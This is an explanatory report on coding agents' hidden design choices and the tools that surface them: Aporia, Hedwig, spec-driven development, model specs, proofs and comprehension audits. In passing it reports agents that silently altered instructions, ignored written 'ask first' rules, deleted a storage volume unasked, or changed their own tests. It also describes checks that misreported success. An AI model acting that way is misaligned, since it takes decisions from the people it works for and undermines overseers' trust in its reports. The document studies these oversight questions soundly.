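Researchers first tried this on single functions. ClarifyGPT, described earlier, turned the differences between several versions of a program into a question. In TiCoder, a 2024 system that Kasibatla and colleagues cite, a model writes a test and the user says whether it matches what they meant. In the search function example, a user could accept or reject "searching for a missing name returns an empty list" without reading any code.

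Pail, the system closest to Aporia, asks about whole designs, collects requirements and points out decisions that the model made implicitly. But it presents this information in four views separate from the code and the conversation, and its users struggled with the amount of information.

AI companies also gave their models general advice. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, published in 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours, but left the model to work out when a question was necessary.

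### How Aporia works

Aporia, the tool that reminded Nikos of double-blind review, runs inside a code editor and uses three copies of Claude Code, each with its own job.

1. The programmer types a goal, such as adding access control to a page. The first agent reads the code and writes yes-or-no questions about how the feature should behave. Aporia shows five at a time.
2. The programmer opens a question and sees the case for each answer, with links to the relevant code. They can answer yes or no, add a comment, or dismiss the question.
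3. Each answer goes into the Decision Bank, a list that stays on the screen. The programmer can edit it, and can add decisions that no question covered.
4. The second agent writes a set of tests for each decision.
5. When the programmer is satisfied, the third agent writes the code, and Aporia runs the tests on it.

Trial users shaped several of these details. They found it too demanding to write out every answer themselves. Getting too many questions at once overwhelmed them, and getting too few left them waiting.

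A decision in Aporia has to be small enough to understand at a glance and concrete enough to test. This suits rules about who can see what, but not a choice that no test can check or a program such as a compiler, whose parts depend closely on one another.

The question Nikos sees covers only hiding reviewers from authors, so he has to add double-blind review in a comment. If he had just clicked "yes", he would have got single-blind review again, this time with his approval on record and tests to enforce it.

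### What happened when people used it

Kasibatla and colleagues recruited 14 people, six of them professional software engineers and the rest students. Each spent 25 minutes on each of two tasks in the conference system. One task was implementing the access control, and the other was replacing a box for typing reviewers' names with a filtered, ranked list. Participants used Aporia for one task and Claude Code for the other, and the researchers varied the order. Both tools ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the differences can't be due to a better model.

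Participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in answer to a question with Aporia as with Claude Code, and 2.99 times as many decisions overall. The first figure is high mainly because Claude Code rarely asked anything. The second is more informative because it includes decisions that participants volunteered. But the researchers had to divide participants' messages to Claude Code into separate decisions, which they admit is partly subjective. Both figures also include any "yes" that a participant clicked without thinking.

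Participants' knowledge of their code afterwards is better evidence. After each task, they described the policies the code enforced, such as which users could see a paper's reviews, without being able to look at the code or run it. The researchers then compared each description with the code.

| Average per participant | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the participant described | 10.93 | 10.43 |
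| Share of those that did not match the code | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Policies in the code that the participant never mentioned | 1.71 | 2.57 |

Participants were clearly wrong less often with Aporia. The reduction was 61% in the plain averages and an estimated 79% in the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for the task and the order.

The last row bears most directly on hidden choices, but its evidence is weaker. Across all 14 participants, the average was 24 unmentioned policies with Aporia and 36 with Claude Code. The difference is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.124), and the data are compatible with anything from 60% fewer unmentioned policies with Aporia to 12% more. The study may have been too small. If unmentioned policies occur independently of one another, about 23 participants with the same averages would have produced a significant result. Even if the reduction is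 real, there were still two-thirds as many unmentioned policies with Aporia as with Claude Code.

Some of these policies may not have been hidden, since a participant could know about a policy and forget to write it down. Others were probably harmless. The researchers didn't ask whether participants would have chosen differently, so the study can't show how many consequential choices Aporia prevented.

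Nine participants said that Aporia's questions raised points they had not considered. One thought they would have missed at least five of their decisions without the questions.

Participants also rated their confidence in the code before and after describing it. With Aporia, the two ratings were closely related (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect). With Claude Code, the correlation was only 0.26, which could be due to chance, and seven participants began to voice doubts as they wrote. Some of them first thought about the design when they answered the questionnaire. A simpler remedy than Aporia might therefore be to have the requester write down what they expect the feature to do before they approve the plan, though the study didn't test this.

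The tests that Aporia wrote for each decision were less popular. Eleven of the 14 participants did not always engage with them, and some found them too long to read. They used the short list of decisions instead, often as a checklist while trying out the finished feature.

### Do agents know when to ask?

Aporia asks questions because its designers gave its first agent only that job. An ordinary agent has to interrupt its own work to ask, and several results suggest that it often doesn't.

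*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which coding agents struggled to recognise missing information, even when asking would have improved their work. According to the same studies, how often an agent asks depends on the model, the prompt and the agent's configuration. In the benchmark of vague instructions for live systems, how often agents asked also varied widely between models, and even between agent programs running the same model.

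The programmers Claudino and colleagues interviewed also had different experiences. One saw little need to write down how to handle failures, because "an agent will typically ask what you want to do when something fails". Another said that if the instructions don't settle a point, the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Both may be right about the agents they use. A failure also gives an agent an obvious reason to ask, but nothing fails when it chooses single-blind review.

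Models seem better at finding open questions when told to look, as in Mitsui's experiment, although most of the points they listed there were about something else. So agents have difficulty partly because they don't stop to look, and partly because they can't tell which of their questions are worth a person's time.

### Learning when to interrupt

People differ in how often they want to hear from an agent. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, surveyed 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. The sample is small, but it suggests that many experienced users want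 an agent to check in sometimes rather than before every command.

Hedwig is a coding agent that tries to learn how often to ask the developer for approval. Developers can set hard rules, such as never to write to a certain folder, which the program enforces even if the language model decides otherwise. For everything else, a small statistical model scores each proposed action from 13 features. These include the size of the change, how far its effects reach, whether it touches security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and how confident the language model is. In one demonstration, actions that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 went ahead with a line in the final summary, and those below 0.20 needed the developer's approval. After each answer from the developer, Hedwig adjusts how much weight each feature gets.

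Shukla and colleagues tested this on two small programming tasks with 11 edits in total. They trained Hedwig on the invented decisions of a cautious developer and a permissive one, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, decided which edits each developer would have wanted to approve.

| Agent | Simulated developer | Check-ins | Wanted check-ins made | Unwanted check-ins |
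|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None wanted | 4 |
| Claude Code with written instructions | Permissive | 0 | None wanted | 0 |

Claude Code didn't ask about two changes to functions' inputs, although its instructions told it to ask about that kind of change. Without any instructions, it never checked in. This suggests that writing "ask me first" in a rules file may not be enough. However, this was only one run, Hedwig started with training that Claude Code didn't have, and no real developer took part.

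Hedwig's approach has a weakness with hidden choices. In the demonstration, the weight on the model's confidence moved furthest from its starting value, so high confidence counted more strongly in favour of going ahead. But an agent that never thought of double-blind review would be perfectly confident about single-blind. The other features mostly describe the kind of change, and the 90-day limit in the shop's deletion job looks like any other number. Hedwig also doesn't yet consider whether a change can be reversed, which is a large part of *L*.

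The language model can also stop on its own. In the demonstration, it paused to ask whether a new function should follow the project's existing pattern or use a simpler one that broke with it. Hedwig stored the answer, so it didn't need to ask again in the next session. This is the kind of check-in that could reveal a hidden choice, but only if the model notices the choice.

### Settling questions in writing

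A requester can also answer many questions before the agent asks them. In spec-driven development, the developer writes a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, usually with an agent's help, and the agent then works from those documents. The practice barely existed before 2025, but Claudino and colleagues report that more than 70,000 public projects on GitHub now use it.

Tools for this kind of work supply templates, but a developer can fill in every heading and still leave important points open. To find out what good specifications contain, the researchers scored the documents of 114 projects against an international standard for software requirements and guidance from the tools' makers. From the best examples they derived EPIC, a set of 40 practices. Several of them deal with unstated choices:

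- Mark anything undecided with a label such as NEEDS CLARIFICATION.
- Replace vague words with limits. One project required results "within 5 seconds for networks up to 500 devices", where another might have written "fast".
- Write "must", since an agent may treat "should" as optional.
- State what the feature will not do.
- Describe what should happen when something goes wrong, such as an outside service being unavailable.

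The label is the most useful of these for hidden choices because it lets a developer leave a question open without letting the agent decide it, though it works only for questions that somebody has noticed. Suppose the shop's owner hasn't decided what to do about subscribers who never log in. If the specification doesn't mention them, the agent may decide for itself. The developer can prevent this by labelling the gap, so that the agent knows to wait for an answer.

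A partial specification can also steer an agent in an unintended direction. One interviewee's team had specified only the database. With no other reference, the agent modelled the rest of the program's data as a near copy of the database.

A majority of the 15 practitioners interviewed agreed with every one of the 40 practices. The evidence that the practices improve software is much weaker. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of changes in the third of projects with the best specifications and 20.4% in the bottom third. But an automatic analyser found nearly the same number of bugs per thousand lines in both groups. The better-specified projects also had a median of 12.5 contributors, against 3 for the others. Larger projects may write better specifications because they have more people to coordinate. Claudino and colleagues treat all these associations as hypotheses to test.

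EPIC also comes as instructions for a coding agent, which can review a draft specification and mark what is missing. In one example, the agent found that a project's instructions relied on a file that only a setup step creates but never mentioned that step. It added the step and wrote questions about the policies that the file left open. This example doesn't show how reliably the method works.

*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes Sdlicit, a tool that makes the engineer do more of the thinking. It takes the engineer through a decision record field by field, challenges the assumptions, and requires the engineer to state and defend the intent before anyone writes code. This partly answers the objection to Nygard's records, that people record only what they already recognise as a decision, because the tool prompts for some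 decisions in advance. The published results concern the documents, which had 85.6 links between them, compared with 15.8 for a conventional workflow. That difference doesn't show that the engineers thought of better alternatives.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and its advice on asking has become more detailed since the first draft. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file. To avoid such mistakes, the model was supposed to identify which actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and ask questions "as appropriate".

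OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Under the new guidance, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction and use other evidence of what the person wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading where it can. It should check with the person if it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

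Covering every reading works well for a question that has two short answers, but it is harder in code. An agent could give Nikos a switch between single-blind and double-blind review, but the agent would still have to choose the default setting.

In the Spec, OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that replaces the person's judgement with the model's own. A model may raise a consideration that the person has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision. In Nikos's case, an agent should mention double-blind review and let him choose, even if it is fairly sure of his answer.

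Another change that may matter for hidden choices is that users can now override the principle "Control and communicate side effects". Mowshowitz regrets this, though he also reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Memory could give a model some of the knowledge a long-standing colleague would have, such as the lawsuit over deleted records. It could also lead the model to apply an old preference to a new project without saying so.

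Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's document consists mainly of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. In theory, a rule can specify when the agent should ask, whereas a model that relies on character has to recognise those occasions for itself.

The models' behaviour only partly matches this contrast. In the benchmark of vague instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked questions more than three times as often as OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini when both ran in the same agent program. Yet in AlShikh's test of clear business requests, two newer Claude models silently changed instructions far more often than other companies' models. Published guidance also describes an aim that models may not yet meet. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its production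 models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What questions cost

Every question takes up the requester's attention, and the agent may have to wait for the answer. If an agent starts a long job in the evening and stops after ten minutes to ask something, it can lose the whole night. It could lose less time by continuing with the parts that don't depend on the answer, or by building on a provisional answer that is easy to change. In either case, it would hold back only the steps that can't be undone.

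Four of Aporia's participants found some of its questions irrelevant, and one described questions as "too detailed" and "too obvious". Yet Aporia's users did not report significantly more mental effort or frustration than Claude Code's users did. Several found it less demanding, because recognising a good question is easier than thinking of it. However, the sessions lasted only 25 minutes and the tasks involved many open decisions. The researchers don't recommend the method for small, well-defined jobs such as fixing a bug. Participants also said they would use Aporia for critical work or when they were unsure what they wanted, and an ordinary agent when their goals were clear.

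Habitual agreement is a more serious problem than wasted time. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. Another would normally have rejected a limit of three reviewers per paper, but accepted it because Aporia showed that the existing code had one. That may have been the right answer, or the participant may have deferred to an earlier programmer's unexamined choice.

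Suppose an agent asks the owner 20 questions about the shop's deletion job, and each takes a minute of the owner's time, for a total cost of $20. The first 19 make no difference. The last is whether to delete subscribers who pay but never log in. There is a 30% chance that the owner would reject the agent's default, and in that case using it would lose $1,000. An owner who considers every question therefore saves $300 on average. But if the owner is used to clicking "yes" by the last question, and has only a 5% chance of stopping to think about it, the average saving falls to $15, which is less than the questions cost. Asking only the important question would cost $1, but the agent would have to know which one it was.

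A careless "yes" also changes who seems responsible. The agent has pointed out the choice, and anyone who later looks into the deleted accounts will find the owner's approval on file. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest trying a list of alternatives instead of a yes-or-no question. The owner can't answer "Delete them, keep them or email them first?" with just "carry on", but could still get into the habit of picking the first option.

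Systems that learn from approvals can make the habit worse. Hedwig infers that a developer wants fewer check-ins if they approve at least 90% of its proposals. Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, probably without reading some of them, and a system like Hedwig could treat their fatigue as trust. Hedwig partly guards against this by also considering how carefully a developer reviews changes, and it kept asking a permissive developer about certain structural changes.

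Finally, some choices arise only once the work is under way. Nobody could have asked PocketOS's founder in advance whether to delete a storage volume, because the idea arose only when the agent found mismatched login details. The same goes for another agent's choice to merge new data with old in the cattrs library. Aporia asks nearly all its questions before coding begins, and three participants had trouble changing direction partway through. It sometimes found faults in its own tests but left them alone to avoid altering what the user had decided. Its designers now think it should have turned each fault into a new question.

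Most people seem to want some contact during the work. Shukla and colleagues cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to a single confirmation at the end. A milestone is a convenient time for the requester to answer questions, but it may come too late to prevent an action like the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. An agent could save ordinary design questions for the next milestone but stop and ask before doing anything irreversible.

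## If people stop reading the code, what can take its place?

An agent can ask good questions and still build something that doesn't match the answers, so the result needs checking too. Usually a colleague has done this by reading the code. Now that agents write more code than reviewers can read closely, researchers disagree about whether people should keep reading routine changes at all.

### The case for stopping

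Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that software teams no longer need mandatory human review. The paper draws on earlier studies and makes three claims:

1. *Agents can do everything that review is for.* Its stated goals are to find defects, enforce a consistent style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. A person reads a diff, while an agent can also take in the complete files, the tests and the history of each function. It can then fix a fault and rerun the tests.
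2. *Having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end.* Reading plausible code closely takes so much effort that people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The faster agents write, the longer the queue grows and the less carefully people read.
3. *For routine changes, human review costs more than it is worth.* It takes up 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations and often delays a change by more than a day. Meanwhile, agents miss fewer and fewer of the defects that a person would catch.

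The second claim fits the evidence of approval fatigue and of silent approvals at the company where output doubled. So the realistic alternative to review by agents is often a hurried glance from a person.

The third claim depends on what a person adds to the agents' review. Suppose agents catch 90% of bugs, a person catches 30%, and their misses are independent. The person then adds only 0.1 × 30% = 3 percentage points, which may not justify half an hour of reading. But suppose the agents catch only 10% of unwanted choices, because they tend to make the same default choices as the agent that wrote the code. The same person then adds 0.9 × 30% = 27 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative, but the reviews of finished code in Mitsui's experiment did almost as badly as the 10% assumed here. The argument that people can stop reading the code is therefore much stronger for bugs than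 for choices.

Parts of the paper's argument are weakly supported. It relies partly on agents' rapid progress on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real software issues, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half the solutions that passed such tests. Monperrus also lists team awareness among the goals that agents can meet, but doesn't explain how.

Monperrus also answers several objections. To catch defects that one reviewing agent misses, a team can run several, ideally based on different models, and require them to agree. If the agents that write and review the code miss the same security flaws, models that specialise in security can approve the code's security. Major design questions belong in design documents and decision records, and ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release. This works for choices that somebody recognises in advance.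 But the agent chose the 90-day limit for the shop's deletion job while writing the code, after the requirements were finished, so the diff was the first place anyone could have seen it.

Monperrus would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally accountable. The paper's conclusion adds changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". Read strictly, this last exception covers every consequential choice that rests on an unwritten wish, such as the shop owner's wish that paying subscribers keep their accounts. A team can't easily tell which changes depend on such a wish.

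### Why some people should still understand the work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They are concerned with companies that use AI to build more advanced AI, where a fault can get into a newly trained model and removing it may mean training the model again. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think AI review should not replace human understanding until somebody shows that AI review is adequate.

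It also helps in practice to keep some people familiar with the code, because the substitutes for reading it require some of the knowledge that reading used to provide. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when the participants had to extend the program without the agent. Someone who no longer understands a program will find it harder to judge a plan for changing it or to think of a good test.

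The two positions are closer than they seem. Monperrus still wants people involved in the most serious decisions, and Bodkin and colleagues don't ask anyone to read every line. They mainly disagree about whether a person has to understand the rest.

### How much people still review

Bodkin and colleagues measured code review in 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, 17% of pull requests carried traces of AI use, such as a coding agent's signature. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

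People other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged pull requests without such traces, roughly as many as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap vanishes when larger groups of contributors count for more, as the figures for June 2026 show:

| How the average is calculated | No AI use detected | AI use detected |
|---|---|---|
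| Every pull request counts equally | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| Each repository counts in proportion to its core contributors | 78.2% | 78.1% |

When every pull request counts equally, a few people who merge many changes can lower the average. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from busy projects with little review, rather than from a general habit of approving AI-written changes without scrutiny.

Forty-two accounts had 300 or more pull requests merged in at least one quarter. People reviewed only 20% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, down from about 50% in early 2024. The fall was smaller in repositories that were active throughout, where the typical rate was 40%. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone, so some of the changes may have been made without AI.

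In early 2024, reviewers wrote 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, they wrote 1.82 for changes with no detected AI use and 1.44 for those with detected AI use. Longer pull requests explain much of the fall, though Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. Their data imply that the average reviewed pull request with no detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, so comments per pull request fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. People in these projects still review code, but each review has far more code to cover.

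### Control through plans, tests and trial runs

Programmers have already largely stopped reading one kind of code, the machine instructions that compilers produce. Ferris and Bonilla recall that in the 1950s, FORTRAN compilers began to produce instructions that people had previously written by hand. As checking every instruction became impractical, engineers turned to standard test suites, comparisons between compilers and eventually compilers with mathematical proofs of correctness. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison has limits. A compiler translates a program whose meaning is already fixed, while an agent has to guess what an underspecified request means and may change its own tests.

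Ferris and Bonilla studied a platform that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. The woman who ran the project had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform herself, so she could not realistically check the code by reading it. They interviewed her twice and examined six months of project records.

For each feature, she described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code and ran the project's tests. A second agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change. She then tried the feature in a private staging copy and decided whether to release it. The agents could store lessons for later sessions only with her approval, and they had no access to production data. She therefore exercised control mainly through the plans, the trial runs, the agents'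 permissions and the decision to release.

She didn't "trust a test just because it passes", so the workflow included recreating known failures to see whether the tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla compared the project's checks with 84 items from four outside security references and found that the checks covered 69 (82%). That is respectable for a system that grew by trial and error, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure.

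The checks themselves failed in several ways:

- Some backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never run and 88 of the other 90 pass, a report like this shows 98%.
- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform's operation.

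The operator could judge a page by using it, but for backups and audits she depended on what other software reported. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that a requester in this position has to know whether each check ran, what it observed, whether missing results stay visible, and what the check may do on its own.

A trial run has one clear advantage over code review for finding unwanted choices, which is that the requester can do it. The shop's owner would see the ticked box for marketing emails as soon as she opened the sign-up form, while a reviewer could easily miss it in the code. But she probably wouldn't notice that a job deletes paying subscribers who never log in, because it runs at night and the staging copy may not contain any such subscribers.

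Ferris and Bonilla looked for misleading checks but did not count the unwanted choices that trial runs caught. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its defaults. This is a single case, so the workflow might not suit other people or systems.

### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written so that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A model may write nonsense, but the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

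Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software using AI") explains that software converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the programs fail. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

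A proof is far stronger than any test because it covers every possible input. There are 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible ten-byte inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 38 million years to finish.

But it covers them only for the property in question. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 specified entry points into the libraries and to a model of the computer the libraries run on. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers have written into the code. A login program that also accepted Ken Thompson's secret password could still be proved free of all these errors.

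The shop's deletion job shows how much depends on the property:

| Property | Could Claude prove it? | What the owner would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The job never crashes. | Yes | Nothing about which accounts it deletes |
| The job deletes only accounts with no login for 90 days. | Yes | The job follows its rule |
| The job never deletes a paying subscriber's account. | No | Some paying subscribers would lose their accounts |

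Trying to prove the last property would expose the unwanted choice, but whoever wrote that property had already thought of the subscribers. Proof can free people from reading the code, but someone still has to review which properties were chosen.

For some software, a published standard supplies the property to prove. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's specification, so a reader can learn what the code does by reading the specification. No published standard covers what a shop should do about subscribers who never log in. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that bugs that break a program's implicit rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. An unwanted choice may be even harder to detect, because there may be no rule for it to break until somebody asks the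 owner.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that if an agent also writes the properties and nobody reviews them, the formal model may not match the real program and the specification may not describe what people want. They cite a benchmark in which the best models' specifications were almost always valid in form but scored only about 46% for agreement with the code. They work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for expertise, but their examples are easy to check.

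In one of them, a model had to put into formal language the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The model added the condition that *x* was a natural number, which was not in the claim. No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, so the "if" part could never hold, and the false claim became provable because in logic anything follows from an impossible condition. The model had made an unstated choice in the specification, and a proof checker would have accepted the result.

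*PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026), a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft, builds a workflow around this division of labour. People review and sign off on the properties the software should have, a checker verifies the agent's proof that the code has them, and tests cover what nobody can prove. Ten short properties are easier to read than 800 lines of code, but noticing that an eleventh is missing may be no easier than it was for Nikos to notice the missing double-blind option.

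Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but says people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A requester who hears the phrase should ask which property the proof covers.

### Asking people to explain the work

Signing off on properties can become as automatic as approving pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. The audit is meant for research at leading AI companies, where a single contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how a model is trained, might consist of hundreds of commits.

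1. *Selection.* Independent auditors follow the company's work and choose contributions within a fixed budget. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or because a warning sign, such as a drop in review comments, suggests that nobody is reading it. They prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that people can't cram.
2. *Examination.* In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display code, but not to produce answers. Somebody on the team must understand each important part. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field as a whole can't.
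3. *Grading.* The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap is enough for a failure. The grade depends on what people understood when they approved the work, and not on what they have learned since.
4. *The gate.* After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use. The pause lasts until the team has filled the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. A conditional pass sets a deadline for fixing less serious gaps. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force in the meantime.
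5. *Escalation.* If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses the authority to release anything. The company must also withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Individuals face no discipline, so they have less reason to bluff.

Random selection works well for detecting widespread problems but badly for rare ones. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, the probability that *n* random audits find no failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With *f* = 25% and 17 audits, this is 0.75¹⁷, or less than 1%. But if one contribution in 1,000 contains a disastrous choice, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of including such a contribution, so the auditors depend on their warning signs to find it.

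The paper illustrates the audit with a fictional case that Claude Fable drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited. A team has built a system that trains many versions of a model, combines several test results into a score for each, and automatically promotes the best. The lead describes the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, the lead answers that the system leaves it out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs. A version that stopped before its safety test could therefore be promoted with a typical safety score. The team fails the audit, even though a reviewer had approved every pull request and all the tests had passed.

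The median was an unstated choice that came to light only because the auditor asked a follow-up question. The audit finds choices that the team didn't understand, but it doesn't test whether the requester would have made the same choices. In another fictional case, an engineer discards an odd benchmark result without a sound justification and still passes because the engineer can explain what happened. Similarly, a programmer who knew that the shop's job deleted paying subscribers and could explain the code would pass, even though the owner would object.

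Nobody has tried the audit yet. Bodkin and colleagues describe its grading rules as immature and propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, in which the auditors could not stop any work. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. If the pilot found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood everything or the auditors had missed something. With audits taking this long, few organisations could audit more than a small part of their work.

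### Which of them would reveal an unwanted choice?

Each substitute works differently on choices that function correctly but that the requester would have rejected:

| Method | The ticked box for marketing emails | The deletion of subscribers who never log in | The median score for unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial runs and tests | Likely, if the owner opens the form | Only if the trial includes such a subscriber | Only if someone stops a run early and checks its score |
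| Proof | Only if a property forbids ticked boxes | Only if a property protects subscribers | Only if a property excludes unfinished runs |
| Comprehension audit | Unlikely, since auditors would rarely pick so small a change | Possible, if the auditors pick the job and ask whom it affects | Yes, in the fictional case |

These are judgements based on how each method works. Ferris and Bonilla's case, the proofs and the audit proposal include no count of the unwanted choices each method reveals. No such count exists for human code review either, so nobody can yet say how much a team would lose by replacing it.

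A trial run seems the best of the three for choices with visible results, because it shows those results to the person whose opinion matters. It would catch more if the requester tried awkward cases, such as a customer who pays but never logs in. An agent could suggest these cases, though it might miss the same ones it missed when writing the code.

Proof is a very good way to enforce a choice, though a poor way to discover one. Once the owner has said that the shop must never delete a paying subscriber's account, a proof can ensure that every later version of the job follows that rule. A human reviewer might forget the rule after a year, and a trial run would cover only a few accounts.

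To pass the audit, a team must be able to explain what somebody specified and what the agent delivered. The difference between the two includes the unstated choices. Explaining that difference is the most useful part of the audit, and a small firm could ask its programmer to do it without an audit, for any change that deletes data, moves money or controls who can see what. This would take a few minutes and would work better with the requester in the room.
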